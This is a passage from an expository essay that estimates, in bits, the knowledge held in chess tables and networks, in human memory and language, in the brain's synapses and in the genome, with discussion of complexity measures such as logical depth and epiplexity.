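| Lomonosov tables | 100 to 140 terabytes | a few look-ups per move | quickest checkmate, ignoring the fifty-move rule |
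| Stockfish 18 network | 108 megabytes | about a millionth of a second per position | strong but sometimes wrong |

### Trading memory for time

The same trade-off applies to many other problems. Suppose a puzzle has ten possible moves at each step, all reversible, and the solution is 20 moves away. If we store no positions, we may have to try 10²⁰ sequences of moves. If we store every position within m moves of the solution, the table has about 10^m entries, and we have to try only about 10^(20−m) sequences to reach one of them. With m = 10, we need ten billion entries and ten billion sequences. Each tenfold increase in memory reduces the search to a tenth.

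Building the table also takes time, so it is worthwhile only if we use it often enough. The Syzygy tables took five months to build, which is worthwhile for millions of games but not for one. We can choose between storing the answers and computing them only because they follow from the rules, so we don't have this choice with incompressible facts.

Search can also make up for a less accurate network. Leela Chess Zero's *Best Networks* lists a 365-megabyte file as the strongest network for Leela, another leading chess program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that a bot using a Leela network without search reached ratings over 2600 in fast games on the website Lichess, far above most amateurs but clearly below the best human players. With search, Leela competes with Stockfish for strongest chess program in the world. A forum user in *Light weight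 engines* mentions a much smaller program, 85 kilobytes in size, with a rating of 2864 on a list for computer players, which isn't directly comparable with Lichess ratings.

Learning something can take far more memory than storing it afterwards. Suppose a secret rule selects some of 1,000 bits and reports whether the number of 1s among them is odd or even. The rule takes 1,000 bits to write down. A learner can find it by storing slightly more than 1,000 examples, which take about a million bits, and solving them as a set of equations. Finzi and colleagues cite a proof by Raz that any learner whose memory grows more slowly than the square of the number of bits the rule selects from needs exponentially many examples.

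### Measures that count time

The seven-piece tables have very low Kolmogorov complexity relative to their size, because a few kilobytes of code can regenerate all 18.4 terabytes. The measure doesn't count the five months of computing or the working memory that the code needs.

Leonid Levin's version adds a penalty for time:

Kt(x) = the minimum of ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p),

where p is any program that outputs x, ℓ(p) is its length in bits and t(p) is the number of steps it takes. Suppose the program that generates the tables is 10 kilobytes long, or 80,000 bits. Five months on 384 threads is around 10¹⁹ steps, which adds only about 64 bits. The tables themselves contain 1.5 × 10¹⁴ bits, so Levin's measure also makes them seem almost free. Even 10¹⁰³⁴ steps would add only about 3,400 bits.

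The penalty is so small because Levin's measure reflects how long it takes to find a program. A search that divides its time among all programs, giving more to shorter ones, finds a program p after roughly 2^ℓ(p) × t(p) steps, and Kt is the logarithm of that number. Kt doesn't measure how much a system must store to answer quickly.

The physicist Charles Bennett's *logical depth* (1988) measures the time directly. The depth of x is the number of steps taken by the fastest program that outputs x and is at most s bits longer than the shortest one. The definition allows the extra s bits because a slightly longer program may be much faster. A million coin tosses are shallow because the shortest program simply prints them, and a million repetitions of 01 are shallow too. The chess tables appear to be deep, since every known short program for them takes a long time, although nobody has ruled out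 a faster one. A deep object is worth storing because it saves a long calculation, but depth is measured in steps, so we can't use it to work out how many bits of memory a fast system needs.

### Tables, facts, rules and networks

Tables, lists of facts and logical rules are explicit forms of knowledge, because we can point to the part that holds a particular item. In a neural network, knowledge is distributed across the parameters, and each parameter affects many answers.

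A lookup table is fast and exact, and it can hold any set of answers, however irregular. The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett points out in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) that a large enough table can mimic any skill, but fails in any situation its maker did not foresee.

A list of facts often stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Paris, capital of, France". With a million possible subjects and objects and a thousand relations, each fact takes about 20 + 10 + 20 = 50 bits, so a billion facts take 6.25 gigabytes. This form suits arbitrary facts, and we can correct one fact without changing the others. It is a poor way to store what a face looks like, or how a small weakness in one part of a chess position affects the rest.

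Logical rules are compact when many facts follow a pattern. The rule "if A is a parent of B, then B is a child of A" saves one stored fact for each parent-child pair. Exceptions take extra memory. If 50 of 10,000 bird species couldn't fly, a table with one bit per species would take 10,000 bits, while the rule "birds fly" and a list of exceptions would take about 450 bits plus the rule. If half the species couldn't fly, and no simpler pattern separated the two groups, using a rule with a list of exceptions would save no memory.

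Rules of thumb can fail even in a simple chess ending. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) tests networks built from hand-derived rules for checkmating a lone king with a king and rook. The rules forced checkmate against every defence in only 8.7 per cent of cases, and against one strong defender in 62 per cent. A version of the network that read the distance to checkmate from a table succeeded every time, so the failures came from the rules. People who know similar rules also look a few moves ahead, so they do not need a rule for every case.

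Networks can combine thousands of weak clues that experts would struggle to write down. Stockfish's developers trained the network in version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions, far more than any expert could study.

Networks are less good at exact rules. In a chess ending without pawns, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the result, so a table needs to cover only ten squares for one king instead of 64. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) gives examples in which Leela evaluated equivalent positions differently. A programmer can state the symmetry once, while a trained network may learn it only approximately. Changing a single fact in a network is also hard, because the same parameters affect other answers.

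A network's file size is only an upper bound on how much knowledge the network contains. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230619-1937* (2023) records a change that compressed a Stockfish network from 70 to 39 megabytes without changing how it played. Language models also hold fewer bits of information per parameter than their files use.

### Separating structure from noise

To find out how much of a file is knowledge, we need to separate its patterns from its random details. A two-part code does this by first describing a model and then giving the details that the model leaves open. Suppose a coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses. Listing the results one by one takes 1,000 bits. We can instead state the number of heads, which takes about 10 bits, and then specify which sequence with 900 heads occurred, which takes about 464. The total is about 474 bits, and only the first 10 describe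 a pattern.

We could also put more of the description in the first part. Kolmogorov's structure function shows what this achieves. For a string x and an allowance of α bits, it is

h(α) = the minimum of log₂|S|,

taken over all sets S that contain x and have a complexity of at most α. Here |S| is the number of strings in the set, so h(α) is the number of bits needed to pick out x from the best set we can afford to describe. For a typical sequence with 900 heads, ignoring small constants, the function looks like this:

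| Bits for the set (α) | Best set | Bits to pick out the sequence, h(α) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all sequences of 1,000 tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | those with 900 heads | 464 | 474 |
| 110 | a small part of that set | 364 | 474 |
| 474 | this sequence alone | 0 | 474 |

The first 10 bits in the first part save 536 in the second. After that, each extra bit in the first part saves only one in the second, so the extra bits just record individual tosses. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that the meaningful information in a string is in the simplest model that gives a two-part description as short as the string's Kolmogorov complexity. The length of that model is roughly the string's *sophistication*, a measure Moshe Koppel proposed in 1988. Sophistication is about 10 bits for the biased coin's tosses and almost zero for a fair coin's.

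Sophistication correctly excludes noise, but it allows unlimited computing time. The chess tables have a sophistication of at most a few kilobytes, because a short program can produce them. Finzi and colleagues add that Chaitin's limit on proofs prevents anyone from proving that a particular string has a sophistication above a certain threshold, typically no more than a few thousand bits. They contrast this threshold with the terabytes of information encoded in leading AI models. Simply replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a time-limited version in the definition doesn't help, because every string then has a trivially small sophistication.

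### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues' epiplexity adds the missing time limit. It is the length of the program P that, among those fast enough, minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data X with its help. For the best program, that second term is the *time-bounded entropy* of the data, which measures what still looks random to an observer with that much time.

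Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Counting every bit of the trained weights would overestimate it. Their simpler method measures the network's prediction error in bits per token (a token is a word or part of one) and adds up how far the error is above its final level for each token in training. If the error starts 2 bits above its final level and falls steadily over a million tokens, the estimate is a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. The estimate is near zero for random data because the error never falls, and low for very simple data because the error falls at once.

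A more rigorous method trains a second network on data generated by the first and counts the bits needed to transmit that data. It takes two to ten times as long as the simpler method. The simpler method's estimates are typically several times larger, but the two methods tend to rank datasets in a similar order. Epiplexity is therefore more useful for comparing datasets than for measuring exactly how many bits a system needs.

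The first experiment used one-dimensional cellular automata, in which each cell in a row turns on or off according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 rules, so it takes only 8 bits to specify one. The networks had to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. They quickly learned to predict rule 15 perfectly and learned nothing from rule 30. With rule 54, they kept improving slowly, and the measured epiplexity was high. The three programs are almost the same length, but for an observer with limited time, rule 15 produces a simple pattern, rule 30 produces noise, and rule 54 produces a great deal to learn.

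Another experiment shows that more computing can reduce the knowledge required. Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predicted the final row of rule 54 directly with networks that worked through the intermediate rows. With little computing, direct prediction was better, and its epiplexity grew as the networks learned more about the patterns that appear and collide. Above a certain amount of computing, working through the rows suddenly became better and epiplexity fell sharply, probably because the networks had learned the short rule itself. The researchers expect this to be unusual and think that more computing will reveal more structure in most natural data.

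The order of the data also matters. The researchers trained networks on records of chess games that gave either the moves and then the final position, or the reverse. The second order is harder because inferring the moves from the position is difficult, while working out the position from the moves is straightforward. The harder order produced higher epiplexity. After further training, both groups of networks solved chess puzzles equally well, but those trained on the harder order were significantly better at judging which side was ahead.

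A reader may also need knowledge that the writer never used. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, while a reader has to reason from the clues to the murderer. Finzi and colleagues tested a simple version of this by generating sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities and hiding part of the table from neural networks. The program that generated the sequences needed only the table. Epiplexity was highest when the networks saw some of the table and had to infer the rest, because they then needed one method for reading probabilities and another for estimating them.

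Finzi and colleagues compared text, chess games and small images. They found the most epiplexity in text and the least in images, where over 99 per cent of the information was random detail. This fits the observation that training on text improves performance on a wider range of tasks. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which a method of choosing training text had improved a language model's results, and found that the method had also increased epiplexity. These results are correlations, and the researchers stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful for a particular task.

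Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes that simulated market data can teach a model a lot, but that the data's epiplexity can collapse if the model is given the simulator's code. Finzi and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size. This guarantees only a modest amount of structure, so the theory does not account for the much faster growth they see with some natural data.

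### When the shortest description is not the best

All of these measures favour short descriptions. Michael Timothy Bennett argues instead that the *weakest* description generalises best. The weakest description is the one that fits the most possible cases while still giving the right answers in the known ones. For example, the rules of chess are weaker than a record of one game because they fit every game.

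The weakest description, meaning the one that leaves the most possibilities open, may not be the shortest. Bennett gives an example with six possible states and two rules that both solve the known task. One rule requires the feature z, which is present in two of the states. The other requires both j and k, which occur together in four. The first rule is shorter, but the second is weaker because it allows four states rather than two.

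Bennett tested the idea on binary addition and multiplication. Each problem was a string of eight bits, four for the input and four for the output, so each operation had 16 correct strings. Bennett gave a program some of these strings, and it found the weakest rule and the shortest rule that fitted them. It then used each rule to fill in a missing bit in all 16 strings. The table shows how often each rule recovered the complete set.

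| Examples seen | Addition, weakest rule | Addition, shortest rule | Multiplication, weakest rule | Multiplication, shortest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 16 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 of 16 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 of 16 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

The shortest rule never succeeded in a trial where the weakest failed. But the tasks were tiny, and "shortest" meant the length of a logical formula, not Kolmogorov complexity. Bennett's proof that weakness is the better guide also assumes that all tasks expressible in the chosen vocabulary are equally likely. Lattimore and Hutter rejected a similar assumption in their reply to the no-free-lunch theorems. In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), Bennett accepts that simple descriptions tend to generalise well, but argues that simplicity is a property of a description's form, not of what it does.

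Short descriptions can also mislead when the data are unusual. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the example of a fair coin that happens to land the same way every time. If it lands tails 20 times in a row, the shortest description is that the coin always lands tails. But if only one coin in a billion always lands tails, a fair coin is still about a thousand times more likely, because a fair coin produces 20 tails in a row about one time in a million. Knowing how rare trick coins are takes extra memory, and that knowledge can't be learned from the 20 tosses alone.

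## How much does a person know, in bits?

Nobody can directly measure how much a person knows, so researchers infer it from what people remember and do. Their estimates range from about 12 million bits for a native language to more than 10²⁰ bits for everything that reaches the brain in a lifetime.

### What people remember

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated how much information an ordinary adult has retained from experience. According to *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988), he treated memory as a kind of telephone line from the past to the future and compared what went in with what came out. He used his own and other people's experiments, in which people read text, looked at pictures, or heard words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. They took tests minutes to days later. Many of the questions were true-or-false or multiple-choice,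 because someone with only a vague memory can still pick the right answer.

People can also guess some answers from what they already know. To correct for this, the experimenters often gave the same test to a second group that had not seen the material. Suppose that people who read a passage get 80 per cent of the true-or-false questions right, and people who didn't read it get 60 per cent. If true and false are equally likely, 80 per cent accuracy corresponds to about 0.28 bits per question, and 60 per cent to about 0.03 bits. Reading the passage therefore supplied about 0.25 bits per question, or 25 bits for a test of 100 questions.

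Landauer imagined that the brain stores each picture as a random string of bits. A person mistakes a new picture for an old one if its random string matches one already in memory, which happens more often when the strings are shorter. Suppose someone looks at 1,000 pictures, then has to pick the old picture from each of many pairs, and gets 5 per cent wrong. If both pictures in a pair seem familiar, the person can only guess, and half of those guesses are wrong. So the new picture must seem familiar in 10 per cent of the pairs. That would happen if there were about 9,500 possible strings, which takes about 13 bits per picture. If the person looks at each picture for six seconds, they store about 2 bits per second.

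Landauer estimated between 10 and 14 bits per item. In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) note that later experiments gave 13.8 bits for adults and 10.4 for children aged four and six. That is enough to tell a picture from thousands of others, but not to redraw it. A harder test, with new pictures that closely resembled the old ones, might show that people had stored more detail.

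The rate was close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material. At that rate, someone who is awake for 16 hours a day would retain about 115,000 bits a day, or 42 million a year. Over 70 years, that adds up to 2.9 × 10⁹ bits, or about 370 megabytes, if the person forgets nothing. Landauer also used measurements of how quickly people lose old memories. Someone who lost 2 per cent of their store each year would have about 1.6 × 10⁹ bits at the age of 70, and someone who lost 5 per cent would have about 0.8 × 10⁹. If people forget a constant percentage each year, the total has a limit, because the losses eventually match the gains. At 2 per cent a year, the limit is about 2.1 × 10⁹ bits.

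Landauer's estimates were all around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. Merkle thinks this is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. The figure could be too high, because people in memory experiments are paying attention to new material, while much of ordinary life is routine. It could also be too low, because Landauer didn't measure skills such as riding a bicycle.

Landauer made a separate estimate for vocabulary. He used a dictionary to work out how many words students at Stanford University knew, and calculated that the sound of each word would take 30 to 50 bits to store. For 40,000 words, that comes to 1.2 to 2 million bits. Mollica and Piantadosi put his estimate for all knowledge of language at around 10 million bits, only about 1 per cent of the 10⁹ bits estimated for memory as a whole. The vocabulary estimate is therefore little help in checking that total.

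Hunter criticized the estimate in *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988), and Landauer replied with *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. Landauer had wanted to help answer questions such as how much a robot would need to know to match a person. But his figure of 10⁹ bits is an estimate of acquired knowledge, and a robot would also need a starting program that could learn that knowledge and reason with it.

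### What it takes to know a language

Mollica and Piantadosi estimated how much a native speaker of English has learned about the language by age 18. For each part of the language, they calculated the learner's entropy before and after learning, and took the difference. They did not try to work out how the brain stores what it has learned.

| What the speaker has learned | Lower estimate (bits) | Best guess (bits) | Upper estimate (bits) |
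|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Sounds of whole words | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Word meanings | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Word frequencies | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

The best guess for how much an adult knows about their language is about 12.5 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes, which is slightly more than a floppy disk could hold. To learn that much in 18 years, a child has to retain about 1,900 bits a day. Landauer estimated that people store about 2 bits per second in long-term memory, and at that rate 1,900 bits would take only 16 minutes.

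The estimate for speech sounds starts from the range that people can hear. One cue that distinguishes "p" from "b" is how soon the vocal cords start to vibrate. A learner who knows nothing might expect any delay between −200 and 200 milliseconds, while an English speaker expects a much narrower range for each sound. Narrowing a range to an eighth of its width provides 3 bits of information. Mollica and Piantadosi found 3 to 5 bits for each consonant cue and 15 bits for a vowel, so they allowed 15 bits for each of 50 sounds.

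For the sounds of whole words, Mollica and Piantadosi assumed a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms and measured how well a statistical model could predict each word, sound by sound. A model that ignored the preceding sounds needed 43 bits per word, within Landauer's range. One that used the previous three sounds needed 16. The number was still falling, so they guessed that a better model would need 10. They left out the size of the model itself, which they expected to be much smaller than the vocabulary.

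For word frequencies, Mollica and Piantadosi asked 251 people which of two words was more common. Participants were right 76.6 per cent of the time. Mollica and Piantadosi concluded that people sort words into about four levels of frequency, which takes 2 bits per word. This assumes that people are wrong whenever both words are on the same level. If they guess instead, half of those guesses are right, and two levels would explain the results. The estimate would then fall to 1 bit per word, which hardly affects the total.

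The figure for syntax is surprisingly small. In a three-word sentence, either the first two words or the last two belong together, so knowing which takes 1 bit. An eleven-word sentence has 16,796 possible groupings, so knowing the right one takes about 14 bits. Mollica and Piantadosi added up the bits for 111 textbook sentences chosen to cover the main structures of English, and got 697. This counts some knowledge twice if the sentences share structure, but it leaves out any important structures the sentences miss and everything about syntax except how words group together. The true figure would still have to be thousands of times larger to match the figure for word meanings.

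### Where the 12 million bits come from

Word meanings make up 96 per cent of the best guess, so the total depends almost entirely on how Mollica and Piantadosi measured them. They treated meanings as regions in a space with many dimensions, where words with similar meanings are close together. Someone who has never heard the word "accordion" has no idea where in the space it belongs. Someone who has learned it knows the region, but may be unsure whether the word also covers a concertina. If the whole space has a width of R, the region has a width of r, and there are N dimensions, their formula for the information in one word is

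(N/2) log₂(R/r).

They estimated the widths from WordNet, a database of how English words relate to one another. For 10,000 random nouns, they took r as the distance to a near neighbour and R as the distance to a typical or very distant word. They tried several versions of each, and most results were between 0.5 and 2 bits per dimension. Earlier research had used between 100 and 500 dimensions. Mollica and Piantadosi settled on 1 bit and 300 dimensions, which gives

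40,000 words × 300 dimensions × 1 bit = 12 million bits.

The upper estimate uses 2 bits and 500 dimensions, which makes 40 million.

The formula for meanings seems to be too low by a factor of two. Halving the width of a range provides 1 bit, as in the paper's calculation for speech sounds, but this formula counts only half a bit per dimension. Correcting this would raise the best guess for meanings to 24 million bits and the upper estimate to 80 million. The choice of 300 dimensions is a bigger worry than this factor of two, since the estimate is meant to give only the order of magnitude.

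The lower estimate comes from supposing that children are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to learn which word goes with each one. There are 40,000! possible pairings (40,000 × 39,999 × 39,998 and so on), so picking the right one takes log₂(40,000!), or 553,809 bits, which is about 14 bits per word.

In *How much information is in a language?*, a post on his website Simia, the computer scientist Denny Vrandečić objects to both methods. He accepts that a child might have a concept of water or sweetness before learning the word. But he argues that people need language to form many other concepts, so the child doesn't already have those concepts to attach words to. The pairing argument leaves out the work of building them.

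Vrandečić objects to the second method because the dimensions also need to be stored. A dimension such as "adult" can help distinguish a girl from a woman only if the speaker already knows what an adult is. He also doubts that such a simple space can hold every meaning people can express.

Defining the dimensions might not take very many bits. At 10,000 bits each, the 300 dimensions would add 3 million bits, a quarter of the current estimate. His doubt about the space itself is harder to answer. At 1 bit per character, 300 bits is roughly the information in a 50-word definition. That may be enough to distinguish an accordion from other things, but someone who plays or repairs accordions knows far more about them. The 12 million bits cover knowledge of what words mean, but only a small part of what people know about the things the words refer to. They also leave out much that speakers know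 about conversation, tone of voice and accents, because Mollica and Piantadosi had no good way to measure it.

### Ten bits per second

Another approach is to measure how fast people can take in information and use that rate to set an upper bound on how much they could ever learn. Zheng and Meister estimate the rate at about 10 bits per second. They count how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits each key. A fast typist types about 10 characters per second, and English carries about 1 bit per character, which gives about 10 bits per second.

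| Task | Information | Time | Rate (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing English | 10 bits | 1 second | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorising random binary digits | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |

All the figures except the one for typing come from record performances. The cube and card figures are base-2 logarithms of the number of possible arrangements, which is about 2⁶⁵ for a cube and 2²²⁶ for a pack of cards. The card champion could not start recalling the pack until five minutes after first seeing it, so at least some of the information lasts for minutes.

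At 10 bits per second, a person who never slept would take in just under 4 gigabytes over 100 years, which is the lifetime ceiling given earlier. Zheng and Meister describe this as learning at the speed of a card champion, but the champion's rate is 17.7 bits per second, which would give 7 gigabytes. The highest rate they list for reading, 45 bits per second, would give 18 gigabytes. The 4 gigabytes is therefore not a strict limit, though no one could keep up any of these rates for a lifetime.

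This total is about ten times the one from Landauer's rate because it uses five times as many bits per second, 24 hours a day instead of 16, and 100 years instead of 70. Most of the difference comes from counting what people can take in over a few minutes instead of what they still remember later.

People with extraordinary memories don't seem to break the limit. Zheng and Meister discuss an artist who draws detailed cityscapes after a helicopter flight. If he correctly remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have learned 10,000 bits in 45 minutes, or about 4 bits per second. A stronger challenge to the limit is a woman who reportedly memorised a pattern of 10,000 random dots in two minutes, or nearly 100 bits per second. But she was a single subject, and no report since 1970 has supported the result.

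### What the rate leaves out

The rate measures choices and leaves out most of the work of carrying them out. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of turning one face of a Rubik's cube. The solver makes a single choice, but the fingers must also grip, push and correct their position by touch. These fast, precise movements add nothing to the measured rate because they all serve the same choice. Similarly, a short sentence can convey a lot when the listener shares the speaker's language and knows what they were talking about, because the words only have to point to knowledge both people already have.

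Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, considers the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). But he notes that the rate could be much higher if it included unconscious processes such as walking. A higher rate wouldn't necessarily mean that people store more, because a walker, like the controllers described earlier, can forget each signal after acting on it. The walker keeps the skill of walking, but we can't work out from the rate how many bits that skill takes to store.

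Zheng and Meister argue that what people learn without noticing adds little to the total, and they cite an experiment with kittens. Researchers raised the kittens among vertical stripes, so the kittens saw lines at angles within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180. This changed the wiring of the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, but narrowing the range that much provides only about 2 bits of information.

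That figure is the amount the kittens would save in predicting each line's angle. Recording the two ends of the range to the nearest degree would take about 15 bits, which is still tiny. The argument works because the same simple pattern holds everywhere in the kittens' field of view. It is less convincing for recognising thousands of faces or playing the violin, because one range of angles can't sum up what a person learns.

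### How much the brain could hold

Estimates of storage capacity start from the number of synapses, which Merkle puts between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵. The capacity ranges from about 1.25 terabytes, for the lowest count at 1 bit per synapse, to 625 terabytes, for the highest count at 5 bits. The opening section's estimate of 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, which Zheng and Meister share, assumes 10¹⁴ synapses at 5 bits each.

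The 5 bits come from measurements of how much synapses vary in strength, which Bartol and colleagues published in 2015. A synapse that can have 32 distinguishable strengths can hold 5 bits. The measurements don't show that the brain uses all 32 strengths to store memories, or that it can set each synapse independently.

The calculation also counts only the strength of each connection. Recording which of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons each synapse connects to would take up to 37 more bits per synapse if any neuron could connect to any other, raising the total to about 4 × 10¹⁵ bits. But most possible wirings would not produce a working brain, so Zheng and Meister regard even 5 × 10¹⁴ bits as a vast overestimate of what a brain holds.

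In the 1950s John von Neumann arrived at a much larger number by adding up signals instead of synapses. He assumed that each of 10¹⁰ nerve cells receives about 14 bits per second, and that the brain never truly erases anything. Over 60 years, or about 2 × 10⁹ seconds, this gives

14 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10⁹ = 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits,

or 35 exabytes. His figure is an estimate of all the data the nervous system receives, and it would measure memory only if the brain kept everything. The brain starts discarding or compressing information almost at once. The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can send about 1.6 billion bits per second, according to Zheng and Meister, but the optic nerve can carry only about 100 million. The typist in their example uses 10.

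| Estimate | Bits | Bytes | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mollica and Piantadosi | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 1.6 megabytes | knowledge of one language |
| Landauer | about 10⁹ | 125 megabytes | what an adult remembers, as shown by tests |
| Zheng and Meister | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 4 gigabytes | everything a person could memorise in 100 years |
| Synapse counts | 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ | 1 to 625 terabytes | storage capacity |
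| Von Neumann | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 35 exabytes | all signals received in 60 years |

### Why capacity is so much larger than memory

At 5 bits per synapse, the brain's capacity is about 500,000 times Landauer's estimate and more than 10,000 times Zheng and Meister's. Adding the information people inherit in their genes hardly changes this. To fill that capacity in 100 years, a person would have to store about 160,000 new bits every second.

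Skills that memory tests don't measure could account for some of the gap, but probably not much. If a person learned 1,000 skills, such as cycling and tying knots, and each took a million bits, the total would be 10⁹ bits. That would double Landauer's estimate but fill only one part in 500,000 of the capacity. Each skill would have to take hundreds of billions of bits to close the gap. That seems implausible, but nobody has measured how many bits a skill takes.

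A better explanation is that most synapses don't store separate facts. Many process what we see or control how we move, and the brain often repeats the same circuit. The human retina contains many millions of neurons but only about 100 types. The primary visual cortex has about 10,000 modules of roughly 100,000 neurons each, and each module analyses a different patch of the scene in much the same way. If all the modules had identical wiring, a description of one would describe them all, and a synapse count would overstate the information in that region by a factor of about 10,000. Real modules differ, so the factor must be smaller, but a synapse count can still greatly overstate how much information a brain holds.

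It is less clear how much of the brain is spare. Merkle describes the brain as highly redundant, while Zheng and Meister find little evidence that it keeps duplicate neurons as a backup. Many types of neuron in a fruit fly exist in only two copies, one on each side of the brain. In people, a small stroke in the visual cortex can remove part of the field of view, because each of the repeated modules there handles its own patch and other neurons can't take over.

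Memories could still be redundant without duplicate neurons if the brain spreads each one over many synapses that it also uses for other memories. Zheng and Meister suggest that the spare capacity leaves room for inefficient storage, which may be unavoidable if synapses can change only according to simple biological rules. Landauer speculated that people can recall facts flexibly and creatively because they have so much more storage capacity than the facts require. A smell, a face or a street name can each remind someone of the same dinner, and finding memories quickly from so many cues may require far more storage than keeping a single compressed copy of each.

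## How much of intelligence is written in the genome?

A newborn knows no words and few facts, but its brain can already learn both. That brain develops from a fertilised egg using the instructions in its DNA, so the amount of information in the human genome should be an upper bound on the size of the starting program for human intelligence.

### How much of the DNA counts

The human genome has 3.1 billion base pairs, each of which can hold 2 bits, so it can hold about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Everyone has two copies, one from each parent, but they are so alike that the second adds little information.

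According to Dynomight's *How Much Information is in DNA?*, repeated sequences make up 50 to 60 per cent of the genome, but the best compression programs shrink a single copy by only about 25 per cent. Other programs reduce the size by more than 99 per cent by storing a reference genome separately and recording only how one person differs from it. That record leaves out everything people have in common, including the ability to learn.

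Compression also preserves letters that do nothing. Dynomight suggests looking instead for the shortest DNA that would still grow into a person with the same appearance and abilities, and guesses that this would take 2 to 25 per cent of the present amount. That is 30 to 375 megabytes, given the 12 billion bits in both copies. Dynomight's own range is twice as high because the calculation counts the 2 bits per letter twice.

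Another approach is to count only the DNA that natural selection maintains. Malmesbury, in *mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, puts this at 10 per cent, which comes to 155 megabytes for both copies or about 78 for one. Selection can't maintain an unlimited amount, because every generation introduces copying errors. Malmesbury illustrates this with messages that people copy imperfectly. If a message of L letters is copied T times, and each letter has a probability μ of changing, the expected number of perfect copies is

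T(1 − μ)^L.

For the message to last, each round of copying has to produce an average of at least one error-free copy. With ten copies and a 1 per cent error rate per letter, the limit is about 229 letters, and a message twice as long would need a hundred copies. Real DNA copying is far more accurate, and organisms survive many errors, but longer genomes still need more selection to maintain them. Malmesbury also cites a 1960s estimate by the geneticist Motoo Kimura that our ancestors' genomes have gained about 0.2 bits per year since the Cambrian period. Over 540 million years, that is about 14 megabytes.

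The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used a similar limit on selection to argue that the DNA that matters must fit into 25 megabytes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that this confuses two senses of information. Selection may be able to rule out only a few possibilities per generation, but as a program grows, many of its bits can arise at random or follow from earlier ones, and DNA that arose this way could still be useful. The objection matters less to a designer, who could replace many of the random bits with others that work equally well.

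### Smith's bottleneck

*Information content of human intelligence and life* (Smith, 2006) gives a much lower estimate. It describes human development as a chain of ten stages. Information passes from DNA through transfer RNA, messenger RNA and ribosomes to the proteins in a cell. The proteins direct the growth of specialised cells and the brain, where electrical signals alter the synapses. The last two stages are an intelligent person and the culture that person contributes to. If all the inherited information passes through every stage, the stage with the fewest bits limits how much can reach the end.

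| Stage | Smith's estimate (bits) |
|---|---|
| All human DNA | 5.8 × 10⁹ |
| DNA with a function | 10⁸ |
| Interactions between proteins and other chemicals | 2.4 × 10⁶ or 3.24 × 10⁷ |
| Synapses in the brain | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Books in the world's libraries | 10¹³ |

The bottleneck is the *proteome*, Smith's term for the whole network of chemical interactions in a cell. He represents it as a set of equations for how quickly the amount of each chemical changes. He argues that we could in principle use these equations and the amounts in a fertilised egg to calculate how the whole body and brain would develop.

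Smith assumes that there are 23,000 kinds of protein and 10,000 other important chemicals, and that two others typically affect each one. Recording which two affect each chemical takes 0.66 million bits. The strengths of the interactions take eight numbers per chemical, at 6 bits each, or 1.58 million bits. The starting amounts take 5 bits per chemical, or 0.16 million bits. The total is 2.4 million bits, or 300 kilobytes.

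That version treats human cells like bacteria, but human cells also cut up and rejoin RNA. If the pieces help control the cell, the equations must include them. Counting them all raises the number of chemicals to 414,800 and the total to 32.4 million bits, or about 4 megabytes.

Smith makes a small arithmetic error. His formula for recording which chemicals interact gives 0.96 million bits in the first model, not 0.66 million. Correcting this in both models raises the totals to 2.7 and 37 million bits, a change well within the factor of three he allows for error. The assumption of two influences per chemical matters more, because with ten the first model would need about 9 million bits.

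More seriously, nobody has written these equations down. Smith estimates the length of a description without showing that it would produce a person, or even a working cell. By his figures, functional DNA contains 100 million bits, so his models discard between two-thirds and 98 per cent of it. Discarding some of it is probably right, because many different DNA sequences can do the same job. But if a molecule's position within a cell or the order of events matters, the equations may need many more terms.

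### The last 2 per cent

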